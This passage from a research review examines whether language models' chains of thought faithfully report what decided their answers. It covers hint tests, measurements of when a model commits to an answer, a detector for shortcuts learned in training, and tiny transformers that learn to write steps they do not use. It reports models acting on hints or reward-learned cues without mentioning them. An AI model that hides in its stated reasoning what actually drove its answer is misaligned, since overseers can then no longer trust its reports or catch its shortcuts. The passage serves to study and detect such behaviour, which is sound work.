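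Barez and colleagues agree that faithful reasoning need not describe every computation, but they require it to identify all the causally important factors. A hint that changes the answer is clearly one of these. They concede that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but argue that any notable amount of it is still dangerous. They also used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers about chain of thought, and estimated that 21.7% relied on the reasoning accurately describing how the model works.

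The two sides partly address different questions. Zaman and Srivastava show that reasoning can affect an answer without mentioning the hint. Barez and colleagues ask whether a reader can rely on the written reasoning, which matters more for finding out whether a cue decided the answer. Lack of space can't fully explain why the hint goes unmentioned, because in Chen's test the reasoning that left it out tended to be longer than the reasoning that acknowledged it.

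### When the answer is settled

Another approach is to measure when the model settles on its answer, regardless of what its reasoning mentions. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) cut off a chain of thought after each step and had the model continue 50 times. They counted how often it reached its original final answer, and considered a step important if it changed that probability by more than 10 percentage points.

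One experiment tested Qwen3-1.7B on 100 stories about personal conflicts in which most readers blamed the narrator, with and without a cue suggesting that the narrator was not to blame. The model answered that the narrator was not to blame 37% of the time without the cue and 95% of the time with it. The share of its chains of thought containing at least one step that affected the answer fell from 58% without the cue to 15% with it, because the answer was usually fixed before the model wrote anything.

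It is hard to tell which steps affect a model's answer by reading its reasoning. In one geometry solution, two steps both began with "Alternatively" and considered a possible mistake. The first had no effect on the model's chance of reaching its final answer, while the second raised it from about 52% to 94%. Language models that judged the importance of steps from the text alone scored far below the maximum that the measurements allowed.

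In *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) detect shortcuts by looking for early commitment to an answer. After each step in the chain of thought, they measure how concentrated the model's probabilities are on a few possible answers, then combine these measurements into one score for the whole chain. In their tests with hints, they count an answer as a shortcut if it is right with the hint and wrong without it.

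The table shows how well the score separated shortcuts from ordinary reasoning in Qwen2.5-3B. Each figure is the chance that a randomly chosen shortcut scores higher than a randomly chosen piece of ordinary reasoning, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Source of the shortcut | Math | Code |
|---|---|---|
| A professor's hint in the prompt | 0.784 | 0.637 |
| A hidden hint that the model learned to use in training | 0.874 | 0.774 |

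In the second row, reinforcement learning had taught the model to use an answer hidden in the prompt. In math problems, the answer appeared as the question's number. The new method did best on these learned cues, which were often missed when only the written reasoning was checked. On a scale from 0 to 1 that accounts for both missed shortcuts and false alarms, GPT-4o scored 0.622 on the hidden math hints by reading the reasoning, while the new method scored 0.904.

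A model may commit to an answer early because the question is easy, so early commitment doesn't prove that it took a shortcut. Zhang and colleagues made this less likely by using only difficult math problems. False alarms could become more common as models improve. In math tests without cues, Du and colleagues measured the share of solutions in which the model was likely to reach the right answer from the first step onward. That share rose from 24% to 61% when they switched on Qwen's thinking mode.

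### How a model can learn to skip its own steps

Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, studied how a gap between reasoning and answer can arise. They trained very small transformers on arithmetic in which numbers wrap around after 96. One example is

2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96,

because −1 wraps around to 96. The model can get the final number from the middle step, or it can skip that step and work directly from the original problem. To find out which it did, the researchers changed the middle step. If 18 becomes 50, a model that uses the step should answer 31, while a model that skips it should still answer 96.

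When all the training examples were correct, the models used the middle step, although working directly from the original problem would have given equally perfect results. The researchers attribute this to simplicity bias, since using the middle step leaves one operation to do instead of two. They then put random errors into the middle steps of some training examples but left the final answers correct. The models kept using the step while errors were rare. Above a certain error rate, the original problem predicted the answer more reliably, and the models learned to work from that instead. They still wrote the middle step, but it no longer affected their answers.

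The experiment shows that a model can learn to write reasoning it doesn't use, without any reward for hiding anything, just by training on text in which the written steps are often a poor guide to the answer. These models were tiny and no cue was involved, so the experiment doesn't show why chatbots leave out hints.

### How much to infer from silence

The rates of mention allow a rough estimate of what silence about a cue is worth. Let *q* be the probability that a cue decided the answer, judged before reading the reasoning, and let *m* be the chance that the model mentions such a cue. Assume that the model never blames a cue that had no effect. If the reasoning doesn't mention the cue, the probability that it decided the answer becomes

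*q*(1 − *m*) / [*q*(1 − *m*) + 1 − *q*].

Suppose *q* is 50%. DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the professor in 59% of the switches that Chua and Evans studied, so reasoning that didn't mention the professor would lower the probability to 29%. It mentioned the black square in 25% of switches, so leaving that out would lower the probability to 43%. At the best ordinary chatbot's rate of 3%, the probability would fall only to 49%. A model may use a shallow cue without mentioning it, which also limits what Balepur and colleagues could learn from reasoning that models wrote without seeing the question.

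A mention is more informative, particularly if the reasoning favors one option and then cites the hint as the reason for choosing another. But a model may mention a hint only to reject it or to check an answer it has already reached, so the reader has to look at how the reasoning uses the hint. Sometimes the reasoning reveals a cue without mentioning it, as when the models trained on always-A questions worked out the right number and then chose the wrong letter.

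Even when a model clearly states that a hint decided its answer, that is only the model's account. Where possible, a tester should check it by deleting the hint and asking the question again several times. The written reasoning is especially useful when nobody knows which cue to suspect, because it may mention a cue that the tester can then try deleting.
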